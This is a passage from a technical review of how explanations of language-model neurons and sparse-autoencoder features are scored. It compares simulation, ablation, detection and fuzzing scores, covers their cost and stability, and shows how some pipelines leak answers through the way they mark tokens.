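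A similar remedy for text would be to sample passages from every level of activation and add near misses, such as ordinary uses of "stop". The OpenAI data release already includes passages from several ranges of activation, as well as top and random ones. A researcher would still have to find the near misses, which requires some idea of how the explanation might be wrong.

### The ablation check

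A neuron can have small effects on the output even when it is very active, so an explanation with a high correlation might still miss the activations that matter. To check for this, Bills and colleagues replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 was running and compared its output with the normal output. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula, which in simplified notation is

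ablation score = 1 − D(predicted activations) / D(average activation)

D is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's usual probabilities for the next token and its probabilities after the replacement. It is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The denominator comes from setting the neuron to its average activation at every token, which is the best guess one could make without knowing anything about the text.

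The score is 1 if the predictions leave the output unchanged, 0 if they change it as much as the constant average does, and negative if they change it more. For example, a divergence of 0.004 with the predictions and 0.010 with the average gives a score of 1 − 0.004/0.010 = 0.6.

The scale of the predictions matters here, unlike in the correlation. Doubling every prediction leaves *r* the same but feeds the wrong values into GPT-2, so researchers have to calibrate the predictions first.

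Atkinson and Feucht describe ablation scoring as the gold standard but too resource-intensive to use throughout. Bills and colleagues found that correlation was a reasonable proxy and used it for most of their results. The agreement between the two scores may depend partly on the kind of explanation, because both are higher when the scorer predicts large activations well.

Oikarinen and Weng used both scores for image models. They describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, for example 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, and predict its activation by multiplying each weight by the probability that the concept is in the image and adding the results. These explanations got more than three times the ablation score of existing ones, most of which are a single phrase. A list of weighted concepts can describe several levels of activation, but it is longer than a phrase and has more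 numbers to fit.

### What OpenAI found in 2023

Most explanations scored badly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, reports an average score of 0.15, with lower scores in deeper layers. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about 0.3%, had explanations scoring at least 0.8. It also said that most of these neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 had not explained many interesting neurons well.

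The average of 0.15 is for text that includes top passages. Chen gets a similar average, 0.160, for 400 neurons from the release, and finds a rule that does better without using the explanation.

Selecting neurons by their published scores makes them look easier to explain than they are. Lee and colleagues chose neurons that had scored above 0.35 in the OpenAI release and had GPT-4 explain them again with the original prompt. The new explanations averaged 0.23. Part of the drop is because they used a weaker scorer and left out OpenAI's extra steps for refining explanations. But on randomly chosen neurons, their average was 0.12, not far below OpenAI's 0.15, so some of the selected neurons had probably scored well because of a lucky choice of passages.

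Bills and colleagues also hired contractors to write explanations, which scored higher than GPT-4's but still poorly. GPT-4's limits as an explainer therefore can't be the only reason for its low scores. Many neurons may have no short description, and the scorer was also imperfect. Atkinson and Feucht report that larger models were better at simulating neurons but had not matched people.

The first possibility is supported by an experiment in which Bills and colleagues looked for combinations of neurons that were easier to explain than single neurons. They started with a random direction in a layer's activity, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to correlate better with GPT-4's predictions, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. GPT-4 could therefore write and apply high-scoring explanations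 when the unit was suitable, though the model being explained may not use these directions, since they were built to score well.

OpenAI reported three other ways to raise scores. One was to have GPT-4 list possible counterexamples and revise its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them. Another was to use a more capable model to write the explanations. The third was to train the model being explained with a different activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its activation.

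OpenAI acknowledged several limits of the method. Some neurons may represent concepts that people have no words for. The explanations describe a correlation between text and neuron activity without identifying what causes the activity, so even a high-scoring explanation could fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. The procedure also needed a lot of computing power.

GPT-4 also both wrote the explanations and scored them. Oikarinen and Weng argue for using different models, because otherwise an explanation might score well even if the explainer misunderstood the concept or used words in a way that only a similar model would follow. Bills and colleagues worried about this too, and checked that people preferred the higher-scoring explanations.

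### Simulation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the method, mostly with newer models and often for SAE features. For example, Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, has a type of explanation called *oai_token-act-pair*. It comes from a modified copy of OpenAI's code that lets models such as GPT-4o write the explanations.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses the correlation to improve explanations as well as to score them. The system groups the texts that strongly activate a neuron by meaning and writes an explanation for each group. A language model then uses the earlier versions and their scores to propose a better explanation, repeating this for about five rounds. In 12 layers from three models, this raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66.

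These scores are much higher than the 2023 score of 0.15, but the task is easier because each explanation only has to cover one group of highly activating texts, while GPT-4's explanations had to cover the whole neuron. Choosing among versions by their score can also favour wording that happens to suit the test passages. Liu and colleagues score on text that wasn't used to write the first version, but if the same text guides every revision, the final score is no longer an independent test.

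Chen tested newer scorers on SAE features, using ordinary text cut at random points. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers, scored 0.331 on average, and an open model with eight billion parameters scored 0.194. Both scored below 0.02 when the explanations were shuffled between features, so their scores depended on having the right explanation for each feature.

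van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much a feature's score changes when researchers repeat the test. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 features per experiment. They changed one part of the procedure at a time and computed the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

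The variance within features is how much the same feature's score changes between repetitions. An ICC near 1 means that each feature's score stays nearly the same across repetitions, and one near 0 means that a feature's score in one repetition gives almost no information about its score in another.

| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating passages | −0.02 | −0.05 |
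| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Rewording an explanation changes its score little, as it should, since the score is meant to reflect meaning. But drawing new passages from the same collection changes the scores so much that no stable differences between features remain. The ten highest-scoring features on one draw did not reliably overlap with the ten highest on another. The high values in the last row may also depend on the passages, because a feature with easy passages keeps that advantage as long as the passages stay the same.

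Averages over many features were steadier. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score stayed between 0.57 and 0.71 across four datasets, two of general web text, one from Wikipedia and one of computer code. But the draw of passages accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. A small difference in average score between two SAEs could therefore easily come from the passages. Testing each feature on more passages reduces this noise, but simulation takes a lot of compute.

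### The cost of a number for every token

Ten passages of 64 tokens require 640 predictions per explanation, or about 197 million for all the neurons in GPT-2 XL. If researchers can read the scorer's probabilities at every position, one model call can cover a whole passage, but scoring still takes ten calls per explanation and about three million for the network. Otherwise, the scorer has to write out its predictions, which takes longer.

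In July 2024, EleutherAI compared the cost of simulation with that of two other scoring methods, detection and fuzzing. Testing an explanation on five passages took about 25,700 input tokens with simulation, mostly instructions and worked examples, and about 780 with detection or fuzzing. EleutherAI estimated that scoring explanations for a million features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost $96,000 with simulation and $2,540 with either of the other methods.

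The first figure seems too high. EleutherAI's price table lists 1,598 output tokens per explanation for simulation, but its table of token counts gives 1,598 as part of the input and only 74 as output. Claude's output tokens cost $15 per million and its input tokens $3. With the figures from the token table, the price comes to about $78,000, still some 30 times that of detection or fuzzing, where the scorer makes only one judgement per passage.

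## Detection and fuzzing scores

Detection and fuzzing are easier for the scorer than simulation because it gives one yes-or-no answer per passage instead of a number for every token. In detection, the scorer judges whether the passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the feature is active on tokens marked in the passage.

Paulo and colleagues justify the simpler answers by noting that SAE features are rarely active. If a scorer correctly identifies where a feature is active, it can predict the feature's average active value there and zero everywhere else, and these predictions already capture most of the variance in the activations. On this view, a good explanation separates active from inactive text, and the exact strength of each activation matters less.

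### How detection works

In the prompt, Paulo and colleagues tell the scorer that it is a meticulous linguistics researcher and show it a few worked examples. They then give it an explanation and five passages in random order, and it replies with a list of five ones and zeros. In one of the worked examples, the explanation is about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". In the sample answer, a passage about a tight end and one that lists a tackle and a guard count as matches, while passages about month names and online advertising do not.

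The prompt has some mistakes. The same worked example rejects a passage about a defensive end, even though that is also a football position. The instructions call for a 1 if the sentence is "correctly labeled", which makes sense only for fuzzing, since detection passages have no labels. The scorer evidently works despite these mistakes, but they could slightly reduce its accuracy on borderline passages.

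For each feature, the test set has 100 active passages and 100 inactive ones. The active passages include ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range, so weak activations count as much as strong ones. The inactive passages are random. In its 2024 version, EleutherAI used 50 active passages and 20 inactive ones. A scorer that accepted every passage would then be right in 50 of 70 cases, or 71%, without reading anything. The group therefore reported balanced accuracy:

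balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active passages accepted + share of inactive passages rejected)

The scorer that accepts everything gets a balanced accuracy of ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5. With 100 passages of each kind, balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

### How fuzzing works

For fuzzing, Paulo and colleagues put double angle brackets around some tokens and tell the scorer to accept a passage only if every marked token fits the explanation. The worked example for football positions looks like this, in shortened form:

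| Passage | Marked tokens | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski | "tight end" | 1 |
| about offensive line coaches: they are large, demanding men | "about", "men" | 0 |
| LSU defensive end Isaiah Washington (94) speaks to the | "defensive", "to the" | 0 |
| running backs … Defensive end Carroll Phillips | "running backs", "end" | 1 |
| line, with the left side namely tackle Byron Bell | "line", "tackle" | 1 |

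The second passage is about football, but the marks are on the wrong words. A scorer that recognised only the topic would accept it.

EleutherAI built its 2024 fuzzing items entirely from passages in which the feature is active, so the scorer can't succeed by recognising the kind of text that activates the feature. It took seven passages from each tenth of the activation range and marked five correctly and two incorrectly, giving 50 correct and 20 incorrect items. To mark a passage incorrectly, it chose *N* inactive tokens, where *N* is the average number of marked tokens per passage. Choosing tokens this way can leave clues to the answer.

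EleutherAI reported that in early tests the scorer largely failed to reject incorrectly marked passages, and suspected that the task was too hard for it. The group suggested better ways of building the items, such as replacing an active word with a synonym that doesn't activate the feature. This would test whether an explanation picks out the right words among similar ones.

### Surprisal and embedding scores

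Two other scores also compare active with inactive passages, but the model doesn't answer any questions. In surprisal scoring, a language model reads each passage after the explanation and again after a default text, "Various unrelated sentences". The score uses the difference in how probable the model finds the passage:

information value = log *p*(passage | explanation) − log *p*(passage | default text)

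A good explanation should make active passages more predictable and help less with inactive ones. The surprisal score is the probability that a randomly chosen active passage has a higher information value than a randomly chosen inactive one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Embedding scoring works the same way but replaces the information value with the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the explanation and the passage.

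### Agreement with simulation, and cost

Paulo and colleagues computed all five scores for 800 explanations of features in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The table shows the Spearman rank correlations:

| Score | With simulation | With detection | With fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.73 | |
| Detection | 0.44 | | 0.73 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

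Fuzzing scores agree best with simulation scores because both depend on finding the right tokens. Few tokens are active, so the simulator mostly has to guess which ones. Detection scores agree less because a scorer can recognise the right passage without knowing which token activates the feature. In 2024, EleutherAI found a Pearson correlation of 0.61 between simulation scores and the average of detection and fuzzing scores, but averaging the two hid the difference in how well each agrees with simulation.

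Part of the disagreement comes from errors in simulation. On a smaller set of 100 features, replacing Llama 3.1 70B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator raised the correlation of simulation scores with fuzzing scores from 0.69 to 0.75 and with detection scores from 0.31 to 0.38.

Paulo and colleagues also estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, at the prices of the time:

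| Method | Input tokens per feature | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

With the same scorer, detection and fuzzing are at least five times cheaper than the faster kind of simulation. The gap can be larger in practice because Claude gives higher simulation scores than Llama for the same explanations (a median of 0.33 against 0.29) but similar detection and fuzzing scores. Paulo and colleagues therefore suggest comparing fuzzing on Llama with simulation on Claude, which costs 47 times as much even by the faster method. That method also requires token probabilities, which the providers of the leading closed models don't release. A researcher using Claude would therefore have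 to simulate token by token, at over 300 times the cost of fuzzing on Llama. Embedding scoring is the cheapest of these methods, at about $50.

### When fuzzing is high and detection is low

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B has a fuzzing score of 0.90 and a detection score of 0.43, which is below chance. Its explanation describes verbs that connect a subject with further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing. The feature is active on "is needed" in "This is needed because Magento" and on "is" in "this is technically correct syntax".

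With the tokens marked, the scorer only had to check that "is" is a linking verb. Without marks, it had to decide whether the whole passage activates the feature, and the explanation was little help because most English passages contain a linking verb. It wrongly rejected both active passages above and wrongly accepted one in which preventing larger problems "is better in the long run". The explanation doesn't mention that the verb follows "this" in both active passages, though two passages are too few to establish a rule.

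A high fuzzing score with a lower detection score suggests that the explanation names the right kind of token but not the context in which the feature responds to it. A high detection score with a lower fuzzing score suggests that the explanation gets the topic right but the token wrong. For example, the explanation "requests not to do something" would help a scorer detect many passages that activate the "don't stop" feature, but wouldn't help it identify "stop" as the active word.

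A high fuzzing score doesn't always mean the explanation locates the token precisely, either. Another feature in the same layer, explained as web addresses containing query parameters, has a fuzzing score of 0.97 but a simulation score of only 0.19. In simulation, the scorer had to predict which parts of the address activate the feature, whereas in fuzzing the marks were either on a web address or on ordinary words, so the scorer only had to recognise an address. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score, since each misses different errors.

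### Typical scores

In the following table, the scores from Paulo and colleagues are medians over features:

| What the explanations describe | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, random explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| SAE with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons (32 most active per token) | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
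| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE with 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |

SAE features score well above neurons, and larger SAEs score somewhat higher than smaller ones. Who writes the explanation matters less. On Gemma's features, explanations by a human researcher had median scores of 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, about the same as those by Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Explanations by the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had median scores of 0.70 on both.

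Other studies report similar or lower values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched Llama 3.2 1B for features that respond to a single language, and found 540 among about two million. The explanations of these features had median scores of 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.75 for detection. For the small model Pythia-160M, van der Ben and colleagues report averages of 0.56 for fuzzing and 0.66 for detection on ordinary web text. Their published prompts contain no worked examples, which may be one reason for the lower scores.

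Explanations can leave out a lot even when the score is 0.75. Andrylie and colleagues print the explanations of two features they selected for responding to English. One describes conversational and narrative fragments, and the other describes structural elements of formal writing such as numbers, dates and conjunctions, but neither mentions English. Over both tasks and all languages, precision averaged 0.85 and recall 0.64, so the scorer missed more than a third of the positive items, but most of the items it accepted were correct.

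This high precision depends on the mix of active and inactive passages in the test. With equal numbers of each, a scorer that accepts 64% of the active passages and 11% of the inactive ones has a precision of about 0.85. For a feature active in one passage in a thousand, its precision on ordinary text would be about 0.006, because the inactive passages it wrongly accepts would far outnumber the active ones. Language features are much more common than that, but Paulo and colleagues note that most SAE features are active in less than 0.1% of their text.

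### Why random negatives are too easy

The "stop" feature, which is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", shows how an over-general explanation can get a high detection score. Suppose the explanation says the feature is active on every "stop", and the scorer applies it faultlessly. It accepts all the active passages. It also accepts any inactive passage that contains "stop" in another context, such as "the next bus stop". If a share *f* of the inactive passages are of this kind, the scorer rejects the remaining share, 1 − *f*, and

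balanced accuracy = ½ × (1 + (1 − *f*)) = 1 − *f*/2

The explanation that mentions only "don't" does not match the four in ten active passages that contain "won't", but it never matches an inactive one. It scores ½ × (0.6 + 1) = 0.80 for any value of *f*.

| Share *f* of negatives with an ordinary "stop" | "stop" anywhere | "stop" after "don't" | "stop" after "don't" or "won't" |
|---|---|---|---|
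| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In random text, *f* is close to zero. The collection used earlier has a million tokens, or 31,250 passages of 32 tokens, and contains 90 ordinary uses of "stop". So *f* is about 0.003, and the broad explanation has an expected score of 0.9986. If none of 100 random negatives contains the word, which has about a 75% chance of happening, the broad explanation scores exactly 1. But on the whole collection, nine out of ten of its positive predictions are wrong.

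Fuzzing has the same weakness. In "Please don't stop at the next bus stop", a random wrong mark has a one-in-seven chance of landing on the second "stop", which a scorer using the broad explanation would accept. Most passages contain no second "stop", so wrong marks fall on words that even the broad explanation excludes.

The value of *f* also depends on the explanation. Random negatives are enough to expose an explanation that fits almost any text. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to descriptions of food, often leftovers. When the explainer was given examples from the whole activation range, its explanation vaguely described tokens near prepositions and articles, and scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. When it was given only the strongest examples, its explanation identified the food and scored 0.89 on both.

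Another feature responds to words such as "buffer". When the explainer saw only the strongest examples, it described buffers that separate or protect things, and its explanation scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. When it saw examples from the whole activation range, it also listed zones, cushions, "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the scores rose to 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection. The longer list may well be more accurate, since the feature's weaker activations do include such words. But the test would barely have penalised wrong additions, because few random passages mention cushions or Buffy. When positives come from the whole activation range and negatives are random, adding uncommon words to an explanation can raise its score, and any wrong ones are unlikely to lower it much.

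Most inactive passages have nothing to do with the feature, so a scorer can reject them with only a rough idea of what the feature does. Exact match similarly gives credit for easy cases, since a tool can score well on common names alone. Both averages may be correct for the whole collection but give little information about the difficult cases. Separate scores for near misses and rare names would measure those cases directly.

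Scoring with random negatives may particularly benefit features that respond to only a few different words. In *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) found that such features tend to get higher detection and fuzzing scores. Their KronSAE, a type of SAE, has features that respond to fewer different words than those of a standard SAE and also score higher. A feature tied to a few words may really be easier to explain, but random negatives seldom contain those words, so they rarely test whether its explanation gives the right context.

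### Finding harder negatives

Adding more random negatives would eventually bring in some near misses, but with *f* at 0.003, a researcher would need about 1,000 random passages for a 95% chance of including at least one ordinary "stop". At the token counts above, detection would then use more input tokens than simulating 100 passages.

EleutherAI tried to find near misses by using passages that activate similar features. Large SAEs often have several features with nearly the same direction, each active in slightly different contexts. If one is active on "stop" after "don't" and another on "stop" in "bus stop", the second feature's passages are good negatives for the first. But both features may be active in the same passage, which would then be wrongly labelled a negative. The group's method didn't fully account for this, so it left the results out of its main findings. According to Paulo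 and colleagues, other researchers have found that many current explanations can't distinguish between features this similar.

Another approach is to have a language model write passages from the explanation and check whether they activate the feature. If the explanation were "stop" in any context, the model would probably write some passages about bus stops, which would not activate the feature. EleutherAI had a model write ten passages for each of 300 explanations and found that for a significant fraction of the explanations, none of the passages activated the feature. Some of these failures may be due to the writing model. Unlike detection with random negatives, which doesn't penalize explanations for being too broad, this method doesn't penalize them for being too narrow. An explanation that mentions only "don't" would not lose points for omitting "won't", because all the passages written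 from it would activate the feature.

### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested whether metrics penalise explanations that are too narrow or too broad. They start with an imaginary neuron that is active on pets, and six images showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table adds balanced accuracy to their three metrics. IoU (intersection over union) is the Jaccard similarity between the images that activate the neuron and those that fit the explanation.

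| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" and "animal" have the same recall, and "pet", "dog" and "cat" have the same precision. IoU and balanced accuracy both rank "pet" first. But "animal" gets a low balanced accuracy only because all three negatives are animals, so *f* is 1. If the negatives were a car, a bridge and a tree, "animal" would score 1 on all four metrics.

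To test metrics in general, Oikarinen and colleagues take a neuron and the correct list of inputs that fit its explanation, and damage the list in two ways:

- In the missing-labels test, they remove each label with probability one half, as if the explanation were too narrow.
- In the extra-labels test, they add random wrong labels until the list is about twice as long, as if it were too broad.

A metric succeeds on a neuron if the damage lowers its score by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, it has to succeed on more than 90% of neurons in both tests, for real neurons from image and language models and for simulated ones that match their explanation perfectly. The table gives the results for real neurons for 11 of the 18 metrics:

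| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | fails |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | fails |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | fails |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| Cosine | 99.5% | 99.3% | passes |
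| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive ranks above a randomly chosen negative. Surprisal and embedding scores also use it. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Only the last five of the twelve metrics in the table passed.

The formula for "stop" also shows why balanced accuracy misses extra labels when a neuron is rarely active. Let *p* be the share of inputs that activate the neuron. The extra-labels test adds one wrong label for every right one, so the share of inactive inputs with a wrong label is *f* = *p*/(1 − *p*), and balanced accuracy falls by *f*/2. If *p* is 10%, it falls by 0.056. If *p* is 0.1%, as for many SAE features, it falls by only 0.0005, too little to count. F1 falls from 1 to 2/3 in both cases, because half of the labels are wrong and precision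 doesn't depend on the number of inactive inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues found that every metric except recall detects the extra labels if the neuron is active on more than 10% of inputs.

Real over-general explanations add related labels rather than random ones. For example, an explanation that says "animal" instead of "dog" adds cats and horses. The researchers therefore repeated the test with real broader categories and got essentially the same results.

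Replacing balanced accuracy with F1 isn't enough to fix detection. If none of the 100 random negatives contains "stop", the broad explanation makes no mistakes on the test set and gets a perfect score on every metric. The table shows the same problem for correlation, which passes on all inputs but fails when the most active inputs make up half of the sample. A better metric helps only if the test set includes near misses, or enough ordinary text for them to appear by chance.

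Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the metrics on neurons whose function they already knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, and measured how reliably each metric scored correct explanations above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, F1 and IoU 0.81, balanced accuracy 0.80, and correlation on top and random inputs 0.66. Balanced accuracy may have come so close to F1 because most of the wrong explanations were other categories rather than broader versions of the right one.

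### How much the test settings matter

Researchers also use these scores to compare types of SAE. Kurochkin and colleagues, for example, report that most versions of KronSAE match or exceed the standard designs on detection and fuzzing. Such comparisons assume that the scores depend mainly on the SAE. van der Ben and colleagues, whose results for simulation appear above, tested this in July 2026 for detection and fuzzing as well. They changed one setting at a time:

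- They used the same four text collections, with the Pile, one of the two sets of general web text, as the default.
- In five separate draws, they picked ten passages at random from each feature's 100 most active ones.
- Either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini wrote the explanations.
- They scored each explanation in its original wording and in three paraphrases.
- They compared three types of SAE for each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

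The table shows the intraclass correlation, where values near 1 mean stable scores:

| What changed | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Fuzzing, Pythia | Fuzzing, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Draw of passages | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Detection scores are fairly stable when the explainer or the wording changes, but not when the passages change. A feature can behave differently in code and in prose, which may explain some of the change between collections, but not the low values for different draws from the same collection. Fuzzing scores are unstable throughout, even when only the wording changes, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on them alone.

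They also estimated how much of the variance comes from each source:

| Source | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Fuzzing, Pythia | Fuzzing, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 60% | 46% | 48% | 29% |
| Draw of passages | 20% | 17% | 11% | 8% |
| Explainer | 11% | 9% | 11% | 6% |
| Wording | 8% | 13% | 29% | 57% |
| Type of SAE | 1% | 15% | 0% | 0% |

The type of SAE contributes least in every column except detection on Apertus. Each column adds up to about 100%, leaving nothing for differences between individual features, so the percentages seem to describe only the variance due to these five sources. The figures are approximate, and the paper's text and table differ in places. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounts for 59% of the variance according to the text but 50% according to the table.

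The study used Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout, so it can't show how much the scorer matters. Paulo and colleagues varied the scorer while keeping the explanations the same. Replacing Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.1 70B raised the median score from 0.70 to 0.76 for fuzzing and from 0.70 to 0.74 for detection, at least as much as they gained by using an SAE with eight times as many features. Two papers that use different scorers could therefore easily reach opposite conclusions about which SAE is better.

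Rankings of individual features mostly change when new passages are drawn. van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features in each pair of conditions. For detection, the top tens from different draws overlapped about as much as two random sets of ten would, which is 0.4 features on average with about 250 features. The overlap was much greater when only the wording changed. On Apertus it was about 44 times the chance level, and about nine of the ten features stayed the same. A researcher who picks the ten best-explained features for closer study may therefore get an almost entirely different list after drawing new passages.

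Averages over all features are more reliable for detection and fuzzing. Across the five draws on Pythia, average detection ranged from 0.611 to 0.629 and average fuzzing from 0.534 to 0.543. Average simulation, which was fairly steady across text collections, ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across draws. With about 240 features, random differences between passages should move average simulation by only about 0.02, so something else must have differed between the draws. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which makes the low stability of simulation under new draws harder to interpret.

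The small test sets probably account for much of the instability in detection. Each score comes from only ten active and ten inactive passages. If the scorer accepts 65% of the active passages and rejects 65% of the inactive ones, and all passages are equally difficult, chance alone gives a feature's score a standard deviation of

½ × √(0.65 × 0.35/10 + 0.65 × 0.35/10) = 0.11

The actual standard deviation between features was 0.09 on the Pile and between 0.05 and 0.06 in the five draws. Chance could therefore produce all of these differences, so we would expect a low intraclass correlation. Fuzzing averages are also barely above 0.5, so many of the scorer's answers may be little better than guesses.

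With 100 passages of each kind, as in Paulo and colleagues' tests, the same formula gives 0.03. The middle half of their detection scores runs from 0.63 to 0.85, a much wider range than chance would produce, so many of the differences between their features are probably real. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring on several draws and treating the results with caution if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5 or if the top features overlap less than twice as much as chance would predict. A larger test set would make both thresholds easier to meet without making random negatives harder.

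## Scores reachable without reading the explanation

The way a pipeline builds its test items can give away the answers. If the marks in active passages usually include one particular position and the marks in inactive passages don't, a rule that checks only this position will do well at fuzzing. Chen calls a rule explanation-free if it uses only how an item was constructed, not the explanation or the text. Chen's October 2026 preprint examines four public pipelines and finds such rules for three. Some of these rules score higher than language models that read the explanations.

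### The centre token

Neuronpedia stores its fuzzing runs, so anyone can recompute the scores. Chen took 500 random features of an SAE for GPT-2 small. They have 1,001 stored runs, all but one by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. A run usually has 20 active and five inactive passages, which the pipeline prepares as follows:

1. It finds a token on which the feature is strongly active and cuts out a passage of 17 tokens around it. In 91.3% of active passages, the strongest activation falls on the ninth token, exactly in the centre.
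2. In each active passage, it marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the highest in the passage. The ninth token is nearly always one of them.
3. In each inactive passage, it marks a fixed number of tokens at random positions. But it restarts the random number generator from the same seed every time, so a feature's inactive passages all have marks in the same places, and these hardly ever include the ninth token.

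The centre rule outputs yes if the ninth token is marked. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, while the language models averaged 0.838 on the same items. The rule scored higher than Gemini on 312 of 500 runs and lower on 59. It scored higher than Llama on 437 runs and lower on 23.

### The number of marks

A second rule only counts the marks. Suppose a feature has activations of 10, 4, 2 and 1 on four tokens of a typical active passage and is inactive on the rest. The pipeline marks the first two, since only they reach 0.3 × 10 = 3. In each inactive passage, it marks as many tokens as the average number of active tokens, rounded up, which is four here. An item with two marks is therefore active, and an item with four is inactive.

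In the GPT-2 runs, active passages have 1.9 marks on average and inactive passages have 3.6. The count rule answers no if an item has exactly as many marks as the pipeline gives the feature's inactive passages, and yes otherwise. It scores 0.969.

This cue doesn't depend on where the pipeline cuts the passages. In Neuronpedia's newer runs for Gemma 2 2B, the strongest activation can fall anywhere in a 127-token passage, and the centre rule's score drops to 0.552. But active passages in these runs average 9.2 marks and inactive ones 19.9, so the count rule scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models. The Gemma result comes from only 27 runs on 12 features.

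### How certain the marks are

The stored runs contain the passages, the activations and the scorer's answers, but not which tokens were marked. Chen rebuilt the marks with the current code of Neuronpedia's scoring software and inferred which version had produced the runs. The inference is plausible because the marking rules in the relevant files didn't change after November 2024, and the GPT-2 runs date from early 2025.

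A wrong guess about the seed would affect only the positions of the marks in inactive passages. Chen calculated what the centre rule would score if these positions were random. The ninth token would then have a mark in about 3.6/17 = 21% of inactive passages, and the rule would score 0.880. That is still above 0.838, but the rule would win on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.16). The claim that the centre rule beats the language models therefore depends on the reconstruction. A wrong seed would not affect the count rule's score, because that rule doesn't use positions.

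### The most that marks can give away

Chen also gives an upper limit for rules that read only the marks. Let *S* be anything one can read from them, such as their number or whether the ninth token has one. Let P₊(*S*) and P₋(*S*) be the shares of active and inactive items with each value of *S*. The total variation distance measures how much the two distributions differ:

TV = ½ Σ |P₊(*S*) − P₋(*S*)|

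It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no value in common. For any rule based on *S*,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + TV)

This is because balanced accuracy equals ½ × (1 + share of active items accepted − share of inactive items accepted). The difference between the two shares is largest when a rule accepts exactly those values of *S* that are more common among active items than among inactive items, and it then equals TV.

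For the centre rule, the two published scores imply that the ninth token is marked in about 97% of active passages and 1% of inactive ones. The total variation distance (TV) is then about 0.96, which limits the score to 0.98. If the marks had the same distribution in both kinds of passage, every rule that uses only the marks would score 0.5, and a scorer would have to read something else to do better.

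### EleutherAI's current software

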